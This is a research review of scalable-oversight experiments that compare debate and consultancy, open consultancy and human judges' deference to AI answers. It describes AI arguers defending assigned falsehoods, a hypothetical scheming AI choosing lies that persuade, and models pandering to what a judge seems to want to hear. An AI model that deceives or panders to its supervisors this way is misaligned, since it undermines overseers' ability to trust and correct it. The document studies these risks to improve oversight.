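The arguer, Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text, and no software verified quotes. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so they had only the arguers' claims and their own knowledge to go on. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy, which rules out the practice effects that complicate the COVID-19 study.

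### Keeping to a general line

An unusual rule also required anyone defending a false specific statement to argue throughout as if the false general statement were true. The debater who denied the ban on supersonic flights therefore also had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed, and told the judge, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The researchers added the rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise exploit vague wording and say much the same thing on both sides.

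The rule could make falsehoods easier to spot, because it forces a debater to tell a large lie where a small one would do. A judge who has heard of Concorde, the supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976, can reject the whole case without knowing anything about American aviation policy. Without the rule, the debater would have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the policy.

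It could also make them harder to spot. Judges caught GPT-4 in the earlier experiments partly because it accidentally included facts that fitted only the other answer, and a debater who must stay consistent has fewer chances to do this. If a judge already holds the wrong general belief, every argument for the false side also fits that belief.

The researchers ran no sessions without the rule, so nobody knows which effect is larger. Annotators usually face a different problem, because an AI's ordinary mistake is often one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate answer, with no large falsehood nearby to alert them to it.

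### Did debate beat consultancy?

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a significant change (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). After a consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

These p-values don't show that debate works better than consultancy, because each comes from comparing one group with its own starting point, not with the other group. One group's change can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the difference between the groups is small or due to chance.

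The COVID-19 results are only weak evidence that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics. Debate's lead over consultancy was significant among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) but not among sceptics (p = 0.2). That doesn't show that the lead differed between the groups, and when Rahman and colleagues tested for a difference, they got a p-value of 0.13.

Carro and colleagues describe tests for comparing formats, but for human judges they report no such test of debate against consultancy. Their figures allow a rough one. The percentages correspond to 92 judges in debate and 80 in consultancy. (The five groups in the study add up to 493 people, although the paper gives the total as 507.) The brackets hold approximate 95% intervals:

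| | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) | −9.9 points |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%; 47% to 68%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%; 38% to 60%) | +8.9 points (−6 to 24) |
| Change | +16.3 points (7 to 26) | −2.5 points (−17 to 12) | +18.8 points (2 to 36) |

The two formats did not differ detectably in final accuracy. Accuracy changed more favorably with debate, and the interval for that difference barely excludes zero, but the result would not remain significant after much correction for multiple tests. More than half of the difference comes from the debate group's lower starting accuracy. The right general belief was held by 60% of the consultancy judges and 51% of the debate judges.

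The judges' low starting accuracy also raises doubt about the debate result. If they had discarded their first answers and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%. The final 57.6% isn't clearly better than that, since its interval includes 50%.

The judges' changes of answer are better evidence. Of the 54 who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. If judges had switched at random, both groups would have switched at about the same rate, so the debates seem to have moved people selectively towards the truth. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 who were wrong at first switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who were right switched to the wrong one. These rates are almost equal, as we would expect if people followed a consultant who was wrong half the time.

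Two other groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed it, one with other people and the other with two language models. When the answers they gave before any discussion are included, 324 people read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points is smaller than the 16 points found without these groups, but it is much more certain, and final accuracy is now clearly above chance (confidence interval 53% to 64%).

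Even then, the estimate of debate's lead over consultancy, about ten points, is imprecise because only 80 people did consultancy. Its interval runs from −2 to 22 points. A study would need nearly 400 judges in each format to detect a true ten-point difference 80% of the time.

The formats also differed in that debate judges read a finished transcript, while consultancy judges questioned the consultant. Letting judges take part made no difference in Khan and colleagues' debates, but they didn't test it on factual claims like these.

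Judges became more confident in both formats. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 in consultancy, where accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 in debate. A developer who used annotators' confidence to identify good ratings would be misled by annotators who had heard only one side.

### Votes among people who share a belief

The highest human accuracy in the study, 65.3%, came from simulated votes. The researchers put people who had read debates on the same question into 72 groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided. Simple majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, weighted voting was right for only two more of the 72 groups than simple majority voting, which is too small a difference to recommend it.

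The average also conceals a large difference between groups:

| Most members' general belief | Groups | Weighted vote right before | Weighted vote right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 72% | 86% |
| Wrong | 36 | 19% | 44% |

Groups in which most people began with the wrong general belief gained more, but their votes were still wrong more often than right. The overall accuracy of 65.3% depends on the researchers having formed equal numbers of groups with right and wrong majorities. If three quarters of the groups had started with a wrong majority, and each kind of group had been as accurate as before, overall accuracy would have been about 55%. Pooling worked better in the hidden-passage experiments, where judges had no common misconception about the story. Annotators from the same country or profession may well share a misconception about a real subject.

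Talking to one another after the debate didn't make people more accurate either. Their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Giving a model a belief

Both groups of researchers also assigned beliefs to model judges. After Carro and colleagues' debates, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people with the wrong general belief. Among models instructed to hold the same belief, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

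The instructions may explain this, because they required the model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, and a model can follow one requirement at the expense of the other. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the personal details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. The model judged debates more accurately than those people did, but it gave the same verdict as they did only 66% of the time. The verdict of a model with an assigned belief is therefore weak evidence of how a person with that belief would judge.

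### Why the accuracy levels differ

Put beside the hidden-passage studies, the results look like this:

| | Before or without arguments | Consultancy | Debate | What supported the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human arguers | Near fifty-fifty | 74% | 84% | Verified quotes from the story |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | Verified quotes from the story |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% | Web sources, some of them false |
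| Carro and colleagues | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% | The arguers' word |

In every row, judges are nine or ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while their accuracy with debate ranges from 58% to 88%. This fits the expectation that comparisons carry over to new settings better than absolute rates do. But the agreement is partly luck, because the last two leads come from a study with better-selected debate judges and from a study where the interval for the lead includes zero.

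The 30-point range doesn't measure the effect of prior beliefs, because the topics, the arguers and the available evidence also differed. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges with the right general belief reached only 70% after a debate, and the mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims reached 71%. If wrong beliefs were the whole explanation, these judges should have done about as well as the judges of science fiction.

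The lack of firm evidence probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. One question was how many quantum computers a consulting firm expects by 2030. No argument can settle that the way a line from a story can settle what Pashkov did, so a judge who can't look up the forecast can only pick the number that sounds likelier. Some of the answers are also less clear-cut than those in QuALITY. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is right depends on what counts as an organ.

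Annotators who are allowed to search the web would do better than these judges on a question about a published forecast. They would not have that advantage when judging an unpublished prediction or research idea, where a mistaken belief about the field would be harder to correct.

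## Assigned falsehoods compared with falsehoods the arguer chooses

In all the experiments with human judges covered so far, the experimenter decided which falsehoods the judges would hear, whereas nobody assigns most of the falsehoods that annotators see. For example, Michael and colleagues gave their GPT-4 consultant an answer and told it to argue for that answer "until the end of the debate".

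### Three ways a false argument can arise

The consultant in the Pashkov session argued for the answer the experimenter had assigned, which was that Pashkov wanted to make trouble for the Americans. A consultant who had misread the story might argue for the same answer and believe it. A consultant paid only for convincing the judge might choose it because better quotes supported it, whether or not it was right.

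| Origin of the falsehood | Questions on which the judge hears it | What the arguer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Whichever ones the experimenter picks, easy or hard | Usually that the answer is wrong |
| Sincere mistake | Ones the arguer gets wrong, which tend to be hard | Nothing that makes it doubt the answer |
| Chosen because it will work | Ones where the falsehood persuades better than the truth | Perhaps that the answer is wrong, or perhaps it never checked |

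The difference matters for debate as well as consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that lying requires believing the claim is false. A debater who sincerely holds a wrong answer isn't lying, so the hypothesis behind debate, that lies are easier to refute than to tell, may not apply. Such a debater might defend the wrong answer as well as the opponent defends the right one.

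### When a lie pays

Suppose that lies fool the judge 10% of the time on half of the questions and 70% of the time on the other half. An experimenter who assigns wrong answers across all the questions will find that lies succeed 40% of the time. An arguer that lies only on the second half will succeed with 70% of its lies.

Whether the arguer would lie there depends on how well the truth does on the same questions. Suppose the truth convinces the judge 60% of the time on every question. An arguer that only wants to convince will then tell the truth on the first half and lie on the second, where 70% beats 60%. The judge ends up deceived on 35% of all questions, and judge accuracy is

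½ × 60% + ½ × 30% = 45%

In standard consultancy, with the same judge and arguments, accuracy would be 60%. But if the truth convinced the judge 90% of the time, this arguer would never gain by lying, and so would never lie. An experiment with assigned positions would measure the same 40% success rate for lies in both cases.

The arguer also has to identify which half a question belongs to. If it can't, lying works 40% of the time on average and telling the truth works 60%, so its best strategy is to always tell the truth.

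### Roger's proposal

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) bases a supervision method on this reasoning. The method is meant for an AI that knows more than its supervisors and may be scheming, meaning that it cooperates only while doing so serves its own aims. The AI picks an answer and writes a justification. A non-expert judge then estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the AI receives that probability as its reward in training. After training, the supervisors adopt whatever answer the AI picks, without consulting the judge.

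Let c_c be the convincingness of the AI's best argument for the correct answer, and c_i that of its best argument for the incorrect one. If the AI knows both numbers, training pushes it towards the truth when c_c > c_i and towards the falsehood when c_i > c_c. Its own motives matter only in a tie, when a scheming AI could pick the wrong answer every time, whereas standard consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the judge couldn't tell the right answer from the wrong one should have flipped a coin instead of asking an AI.

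Roger argues that open consultancy can even beat debate when the judge is erratic. In one toy model, the convincingness of the right answer varies around an average of ε and that of the wrong answer around −ε, both with a standard deviation of σ. If ε is a tenth of σ, the right answer is more convincing, and so wins the debate, only about 56% of the time. A consultant who can't predict this variation does best by always defending the right answer, because it is more convincing on average, so open consultancy is right every time.

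That advantage disappears if the consultant can predict the judge. A consultant who could do this would defend whichever answer the judge would find more convincing, and would be right 56% of the time, the same as debate. Open consultancy is therefore safest with an AI that answers questions well but has little ability to predict the judge, and a model trained on millions of ratings may predict its raters quite well.

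Open consultancy also lets a consultant do a long calculation honestly and then choose to defend the result. A debater with an assigned answer risks reaching the other answer by reasoning step by step in front of the judge.

Roger notes that ordinary RLHF is nearly the same as open consultancy, because on many questions a reward model's score depends on how convincing it finds the output to be. The reward model may already have learned some of the answers, which is one difference. When neither the annotators nor the reward model have the answer, RLHF, like open consultancy, relies on the truth being easier to argue for than the falsehood.

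Even when the consultant chooses which answer to defend, Roger wants the judge to score the argument as if the answer had been assigned at random. A judge who noticed that the consultant was nearly always right might give every answer the top score, and the consultant could then learn nothing from the reward.

### Michael's and Khan's objections

Julian Michael, the lead author of the study with human debaters, replied in the comments on *Open consultancy* that the idea works equally well for debate. If developers trained a model to win debates, it would also learn to pick the answers that win. The fair comparison is therefore between open consultancy and an equally open form of debate. Roger agreed and admitted not having thought about debate as a training reward.

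Michael also defended the even odds in the experiments. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says is also right 90% of the time, without supervising anything. Starting at 50% makes it easier to see how much a format helps the judge. Michael added that judges of a mostly reliable model might stop paying attention, and that supervisors might have to concentrate on cases where the model is likely to be wrong, which would bring the odds back towards even.

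Akbir Khan, who led the study with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, further argued in a comment that also appears in *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies* that the same argument can be convincing in one format and not in another. In debate, the judge has to choose, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 1, but in consultancy nothing links c_c to c_i, because the judge hears only one argument. Khan gives the example of a non-expert who might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and might just as easily accept one that it is irrational.

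Khan therefore sees no reason to expect c_c > c_i in consultancy, particularly when the judge knows far less than the arguer. If c_i is larger, letting the AI choose is worse than assigning answers at random, because the AI can lie every time. Roger answered that only experiments can show which tasks this happens on, but conceded that the post may have overstated the case for open consultancy.

The experiments with human judges provide some evidence on this. The table shows how often judges sided with the consultant:

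| Consultant | When defending the right answer | When defending the wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, science fiction | About 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| GPT-4, science fiction | 74% | 13% | 61 points |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 84% | 63% | 21 points |

The truth was more convincing on average in all three cases, which supports Roger. But the gap was much smaller for the COVID-19 claims, where judges had no verified quotes to rely on. Roger also cites Khan and colleagues, who found that right answers convinced a model judge far more often than wrong ones did. That gap in win rates narrowed when the consultant had more drafts to choose from, though Roger expected it to widen if measured in log odds.

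Average results cannot show whether an arguer that chooses its answers would gain by lying, because it could lie only on the questions where judges accept the false answer more often than the true one. Identifying those questions would take many judgments of both sides of each question. Khan and colleagues' main test had about ten human consultancy judgments per question, or roughly five per side, which is too few.

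*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring the "agent score difference", which is how much more reward an arguer receives for defending the true answer than for defending the false one. Unlike judge accuracy, this measure doesn't improve when a judge simply believes a mostly truthful model. It is an average, so researchers would also have to report how it varies between questions.

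### Kenton and colleagues' "open" results

Kenton and colleagues report results for open consultancy, but their consultant did not choose which answer to defend. They had already run every question with the consultant arguing each side, and kept the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when it answered the question directly, having read the article if there was one. In the first version of the paper, they mistakenly used the judge's direct answers instead. They corrected the figures in July 2024, after Roger observed that weak judges would have done better by just trusting the consultant.

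The wrong answers left after this filtering are therefore mistakes the model would have made even with no judge to persuade, rather than falsehoods it chose for their chance of persuading one.

The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. Judges were about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. They accepted the model's own wrong answers more often than wrong answers in general, but accepted its own right answers about as often as right answers in general.

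Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions the consultant gets wrong are harder than average. The instructions can't explain the difference, because the sessions and instructions are the same. Errors shared by the consultant and the judge probably explain part of it. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge and nothing was hidden, selecting the questions the consultant got wrong also selected those the judge would have got wrong by itself, so low accuracy there is weak evidence of persuasion. Human annotators presumably share fewer of a model's errors, but they may share its popular misconceptions.

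The researchers applied the same filter to debates, calling the debater who defended the model's own answer the protagonist. Judges noticed the protagonist's mistakes much more often than the consultant's, but they also rejected slightly more of its right answers. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If debate costs *x* points of accuracy when the model is right and gains *y* points when it is wrong, the two balance when

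*y* / *x* = share correct / (1 − share correct)

To match open consultancy's overall accuracy when 88% of the chosen answers are correct, debate has to gain more than seven points on the wrong answers for every point it loses on the correct ones. When 71% are correct, it needs to gain about two and a half. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than debate on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks, debate roughly matched open consultancy with the strongest judge and did worse with weaker judges.

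Kenton and colleagues still think debate looks better for training, because a judge who approves the model's mistakes teaches the model to repeat them. Avoiding this is a reasonable priority, but rejecting right answers also harms training.

Roger was not surprised that judges missed the consultant's mistakes. Roger thinks open consultancy can get a model to reveal what it believes but can't correct the model when those beliefs are wrong. Roger's preferred test is to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible and see whether it starts defending answers it thinks are wrong. A harsher version would add a small reward for bad answers, to check whether training pushes towards honesty or the first result was luck.

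Filtering old transcripts can't replace this test, because the model had no incentive to choose an easy lie. Training on human approval comes closer to providing that incentive. For sincere mistakes, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment that tested open consultancy on people rather than models.

### Choosing what the judge wants to hear

In the 2025 study, Carro's group asked models to choose what to argue. The researchers first put 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion to four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, then a reworded version. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent, and treated each model's usual answer as its belief.

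They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, whom they described as likely to disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, if the model thought duty should come before revenge, they described the judge as a vindictive person who approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely switched when given no description of the judge.

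This is the closest any of these studies comes to an arguer choosing a position because it will persuade the judge. The models did this without being trained to, after a prompt gave them the goal of persuading. But the vindictive judge was fictional, and the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective, so the study can't show whether pandering would have worked. The questions also had no right answers, so we can't tell how readily the models would have abandoned a true answer.

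The study also found that models won more often when arguing for their own beliefs than against them, in both debate and consultancy. Yet when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and attacked the other side more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as research on people indicates, but they doubt that this applies to AI.

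A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the models. One question was whether a student should look up answers on the internet during an online exam. The models answered no, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably favored that answer too. A model defending cheating would have to argue harder, and would write a better argument but still lose. The results fit this explanation because the judge chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, regardless of which model was arguing. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's own beliefs mattered a great deal.

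If that is the explanation, the study shows that a position is easier to defend when the judge already holds it, not that conviction makes a model more persuasive. Sincere mistakes have the same advantage whenever annotators share them.

### Models that lie badly

Companies train their models to be honest, which may make the models poor stand-ins for a deceptive AI. Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and Khan's team calls it a major limitation of their work with GPT-4-Turbo. Khan's team tried a version of GPT-4 from before this training, but it could hardly follow instructions. No company offered the "helpful-only" model they wanted, which would have been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid lying.

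*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (David Rein, 2024) describes a project that failed for this reason. The judges were five non-programmers who had all worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. They saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the code would produce. Nothing was hidden from them, and they could search the web. The capability gap was large, and a skilful liar could have invented rules of the programming language to support the wrong answer.

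The models did not defend their assigned falsehoods very cleverly. GPT-4-Turbo had to argue that a function counting the sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 instead of 0 for the input "Hello world". It told the judge that the function applied an "abstract evaluative condition". A second pilot used harder code and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions mentioned misleading anyone. On easy questions, it sometimes switched to the right answer halfway through. It argued for false answers more readily on harder questions, but the debater with the right answer also made more mistakes, and one consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5.

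Judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies and 16 of 20 debates. The average confidence figures Rein reports imply that the consultant defended a wrong answer in only seven of the consultancies, and that the judges rejected it every time. If lies worked 35% of the time, all seven would still fail about 5% of the time. The transcripts give better evidence than this count does that these models could not lie well.

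Rein did not take this as evidence against debate. The researchers wanted to study judges whom an AI could exploit, so the experiment wasn't valid when its consultants fooled nobody. That is a sensible reason to stop, but if researchers abandon tasks on which assigned lies fail, the published results will make such lies look more successful than they are across all tasks. Khan and colleagues also preferred stories partly because their model tended to concede on other material.

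Honesty training doesn't always make a model bad at arguing for falsehoods. GPT-4o, for example, argued successfully for false claims about COVID-19, possibly because it could cite existing misinformation instead of making things up.

Annotators also rate honesty-trained models. When such a model makes a sincere mistake, it has nothing to conceal, and its training gives it no reason to argue badly. The reluctance to lie that spoiled the coding experiment would therefore not protect annotators from ordinary errors.

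### Arguers who can change their minds

Jiang and colleagues used questions that only one of two strong models had answered correctly, and required each model to keep defending its first answer in the debate. They did not assign wrong answers, so the judge heard a sincere mistake argued against a right answer, unlike in most earlier debates.

In the format that let the models change their minds, they looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and had up to five rounds to adopt each other's answers. Judges did best on average with this format, but they did badly with it on 88 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64% of these questions and GPT-4o on 36%. Judges were right about 38% of the time after the two models had discussed the questions, compared with about 57% when they read the models' separate cases without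 any discussion.

The models nearly always ended in agreement, so Claude must often have given up a right answer for GPT-4o's wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". It leaves the judge worse off than a debate would in one respect, because neither model defends the right answer. The other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did better after discussion than with separate cases on the same questions, so the trap depends on which models are paired.

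A model that isn't allowed to change its answer can thus keep a mistaken one, but allowing the change can lead it to adopt the other model's mistake. The study tests only honest mistakes, because Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They expect dishonest models to undermine both formats. They also left out every question that both models got wrong, although some of those mistakes would be especially hard for an annotator to catch because the second model would not dispute them.

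### Which way the measured rate is wrong

Experiments with assigned falsehoods measure how often a false argument leaves the judge with the wrong answer (40% of the time for human consultants, for example). Each feature of these experiments makes that rate too high or too low as a prediction for annotation, and the direction can depend on where the falsehoods in annotation come from.

| Feature of the experiments | As a prediction for sincere mistakes | As a prediction for falsehoods chosen to persuade |
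|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fall on easy and hard questions alike | Too low | Too low |
| The arguer knows what it has to hide | Too high | Roughly right, if the arguer knows the truth |
| Honesty-trained models argue against their own answers | Too low | Too low, if training on persuasion removes the reluctance |
| Judges know that the consultant is often lying | Too low | Too low |

The first row has the best support because Kenton and colleagues observed the effect for sincere mistakes, though only with model judges. For chosen falsehoods, the effect follows from the selection example if the arguer can predict the judge. The third row doesn't apply to human arguers.

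The second row is the main reason to think the measured rates could be too high. The consultant in the Pashkov session knew about the invoice in the stolen car and deliberately left it out. A consultant who had honestly misread the story would have had no reason to omit it, and might have quoted it when the judge asked for contrary evidence. No experiment has compared a deliberate lie with an honest mistake on the same question, so nobody knows how much this difference affects the rates.

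The rate is therefore probably too low for falsehoods chosen to persuade. The effects conflict for sincere mistakes, but most of them also suggest that the rate is too low.

Judges can accept a larger share of falsehoods and still be deceived less often overall if the model is wrong less often. In standard consultancy, half the answers are wrong, so a judge who accepts 40% of the wrong answers is deceived in 20% of all sessions. If a model is instead wrong 12% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on questions with a hidden text, and the judge accepts 70% of its wrong answers, the judge would be deceived in only about 8% of sessions. A model that chose its answers to persuade could be wrong more often and still have a high share of its falsehoods accepted. In the example with two halves, such a model deceived the judge on 35% of all questions.

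## Human judges checking an AI that is usually right

If a model is right 88% of the time, a judge who believes every answer it gives will also be right 88% of the time. This is deference, which means accepting the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it right. Khan and colleagues' judges reached the same accuracy in debates, though on different questions. In standard consultancy, a judge who always deferred would be right only 50% of the time, because the experimenter assigns the arguer the wrong answer in half the cases.

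### Why experimenters make the arguer wrong half the time

Experimenters made the AI right half the time partly so that judges would gain nothing by deferring to it. A judge who believes every answer scores 50%, so any higher accuracy must come from something the judge learned in the session. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues point out in *Confirmation bias* that even odds also give an experiment equal statistical power for right and wrong answers. Suppose judges in a 100-session experiment reject 60% of wrong answers. If 50 answers are wrong, the standard error of that 60% is about 7 percentage points. If the AI is right nine times in ten, only ten answers are wrong, and the standard error is about 15 points.

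A format's benefit is also easier to see when the two answers are equally likely, as Michael argued in reply to *Open consultancy*. The judge then starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the judge hears the answer of an AI they know is right 90% of the time, only 0.47 bits remain, so the formats have less room to differ.

Telling judges in standard consultancy that half the answers are wrong suits an experiment that compares formats, but it puts them in a different position from annotators. After rating a few hundred outputs, an annotator will have noticed that the AI is mostly right. Psychologists call the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and to neglect information that contradicts it, automation bias. Judges who know that half the answers are wrong have good reason to resist it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that even highly trained evaluators would start by assuming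 that a model is competent, because they are being paid to evaluate it.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each work through 48 questions over several weeks, judging an AI's answers. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. The AI, GPT-4, chose its own answers and got 36 right and 12 wrong. The researchers told the judges that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

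For each question, the judge first estimated the probability of each answer unaided, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave a new estimate. The judge then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half the judges also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs it had translated as "cry" and "scream".

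| | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | – | 75% | – |
| GPT-4's answer and own research | About half of the 106 | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with GPT-4's research questions | The other half | 73% | 6 points |
| Own research only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

Despite all their research, the judges were no more accurate than GPT-4. Their accuracy of 74% equals about 35.5 of the 48 questions, and a judge who copied every GPT-4 answer would have got 36 right. The judges caught some of GPT-4's mistakes, but they rejected at least as many correct answers.

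The research questions did not help either. In the first wave of 67 people, judges who had them were slightly less accurate than judges who did not (72% against 74%), and in the second wave of 39 there was no clear difference. Experts later reviewed the research questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

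### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Judges became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One judge who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a judge's research turns up no problem. Suppose research would expose 30% of GPT-4's wrong answers and cast doubt on 5% of its right ones. A judge who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right should rise to about 80% after finding no problem, though the answer will sometimes be wrong. A judge who finds a problem should drop to about 33%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%.

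Since it rose instead, the judges seem to have read too much into what they found. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits existing beliefs. But GPT-4 was trained on much of the same web that the judges were searching, so the same sources may have misled both. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how people did on the same 12 questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and only ten people worked without it.

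The judges moved towards GPT-4's answer less strongly when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not trusting it blindly. Paying them for right answers made little difference. In the second wave, Recchia and colleagues paid a $15 bonus for each one, and confidence in wrong answers still rose.

The scores of the ten people without AI help varied far more than those of the 106 judges who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have moved the scores of both strong and weak judges closer to GPT-4's own 75%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group without AI help was small and the researchers recruited it separately.

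### Questioning the AI directly

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people from Prolific questioned GPT-3.5 in conversation, with no web search. Each answered four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The conversation raised the participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying GPT-3.5's direct answers.

Half of the judges first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other judges. Only the judges who had not read the arguments were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5 itself, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did seem to help where help mattered most, on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Judges who had read both sides were more accurate on those questions (p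 < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

We can also work out from the published figures how often people caught a mistake. Each participant had one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) answered it correctly. Since they were right on 71% of questions overall, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got right.

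Even the 38% is too high as a measure of how well participants could detect errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had clicked the wrong option by mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. The other 40 people, about a fifth of the 192, got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose mistaken beliefs were consistent, or one that was good at deceiving.

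These results are consistent with a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Confirmation bias*, of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was the better one, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

### An earlier success that may owe something to deference

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model did better than either the model alone or people working without it, on the MMLU exam questions and on QuALITY with a five-minute limit. The researchers credited this partly to participants' cross-examining the model.

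Recchia and colleagues analyzed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right, and accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model at all. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no detectable association with accuracy.

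They suggest that many participants answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Some invented numbers show how this could beat both the person and the model. Suppose a person feels sure about 30% of four-option questions, is right on 90% of those, and can only guess at the rest. Alone, the person scores about 45%. With a model that is right 70% of the time on every question, the combination scores

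0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%

without the person having checked anything. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy gives 93.5%, and the person is now a slight hindrance.

The message counts are weak evidence for this account, since people probably send more messages about questions they find hard, and would get more of those wrong however they used the model. The account also can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where nobody knew the stories beforehand. Deference may well explain part of the MMLU result, but the transcripts don't show how much.

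### When judging is worse than deferring

Let *s* again be the share correct, *a* the judge's accuracy when the AI is right, and *b* the judge's accuracy when it is wrong. Deference has an accuracy of *s*, so judging beats it only when

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* > *s*

which rearranges to

*s* < *b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*)

Above this threshold, the judge loses more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. For the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' study, who deceived judges 40% of the time, *b* is 60% and *a* is about 88%. The threshold is therefore 0.60 / 0.72, or about 83%.

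The 88% assumes that consultants defended the wrong answer in exactly half the sessions. If they did so in 45% or 55% of them, the threshold would be about 80% or 87%. The same calculation for other experiments gives lower thresholds:

| Who the judge was checking | *a* | *b* | Share correct above which deference wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultants, science fiction | 88% | 60% | 83% |
| GPT-4 as consultant, science fiction | 74% | 87% | 77% |
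| GPT-4o as consultant, COVID-19 claims | 84% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 in conversation, law, medicine and Lojban | 82% | 38% | 68% |

Today's models probably exceed all four thresholds on most everyday questions. But it is unknown how often they are right on outputs that nobody can check, which is what matters for oversight.

Even above the threshold, a judge's doubts are worth having. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the judge has the *a* and *b* of the first row. When this judge rejects an answer, the probability that it really is wrong is

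(0.1 × 0.60) / (0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.12) ≈ 36%

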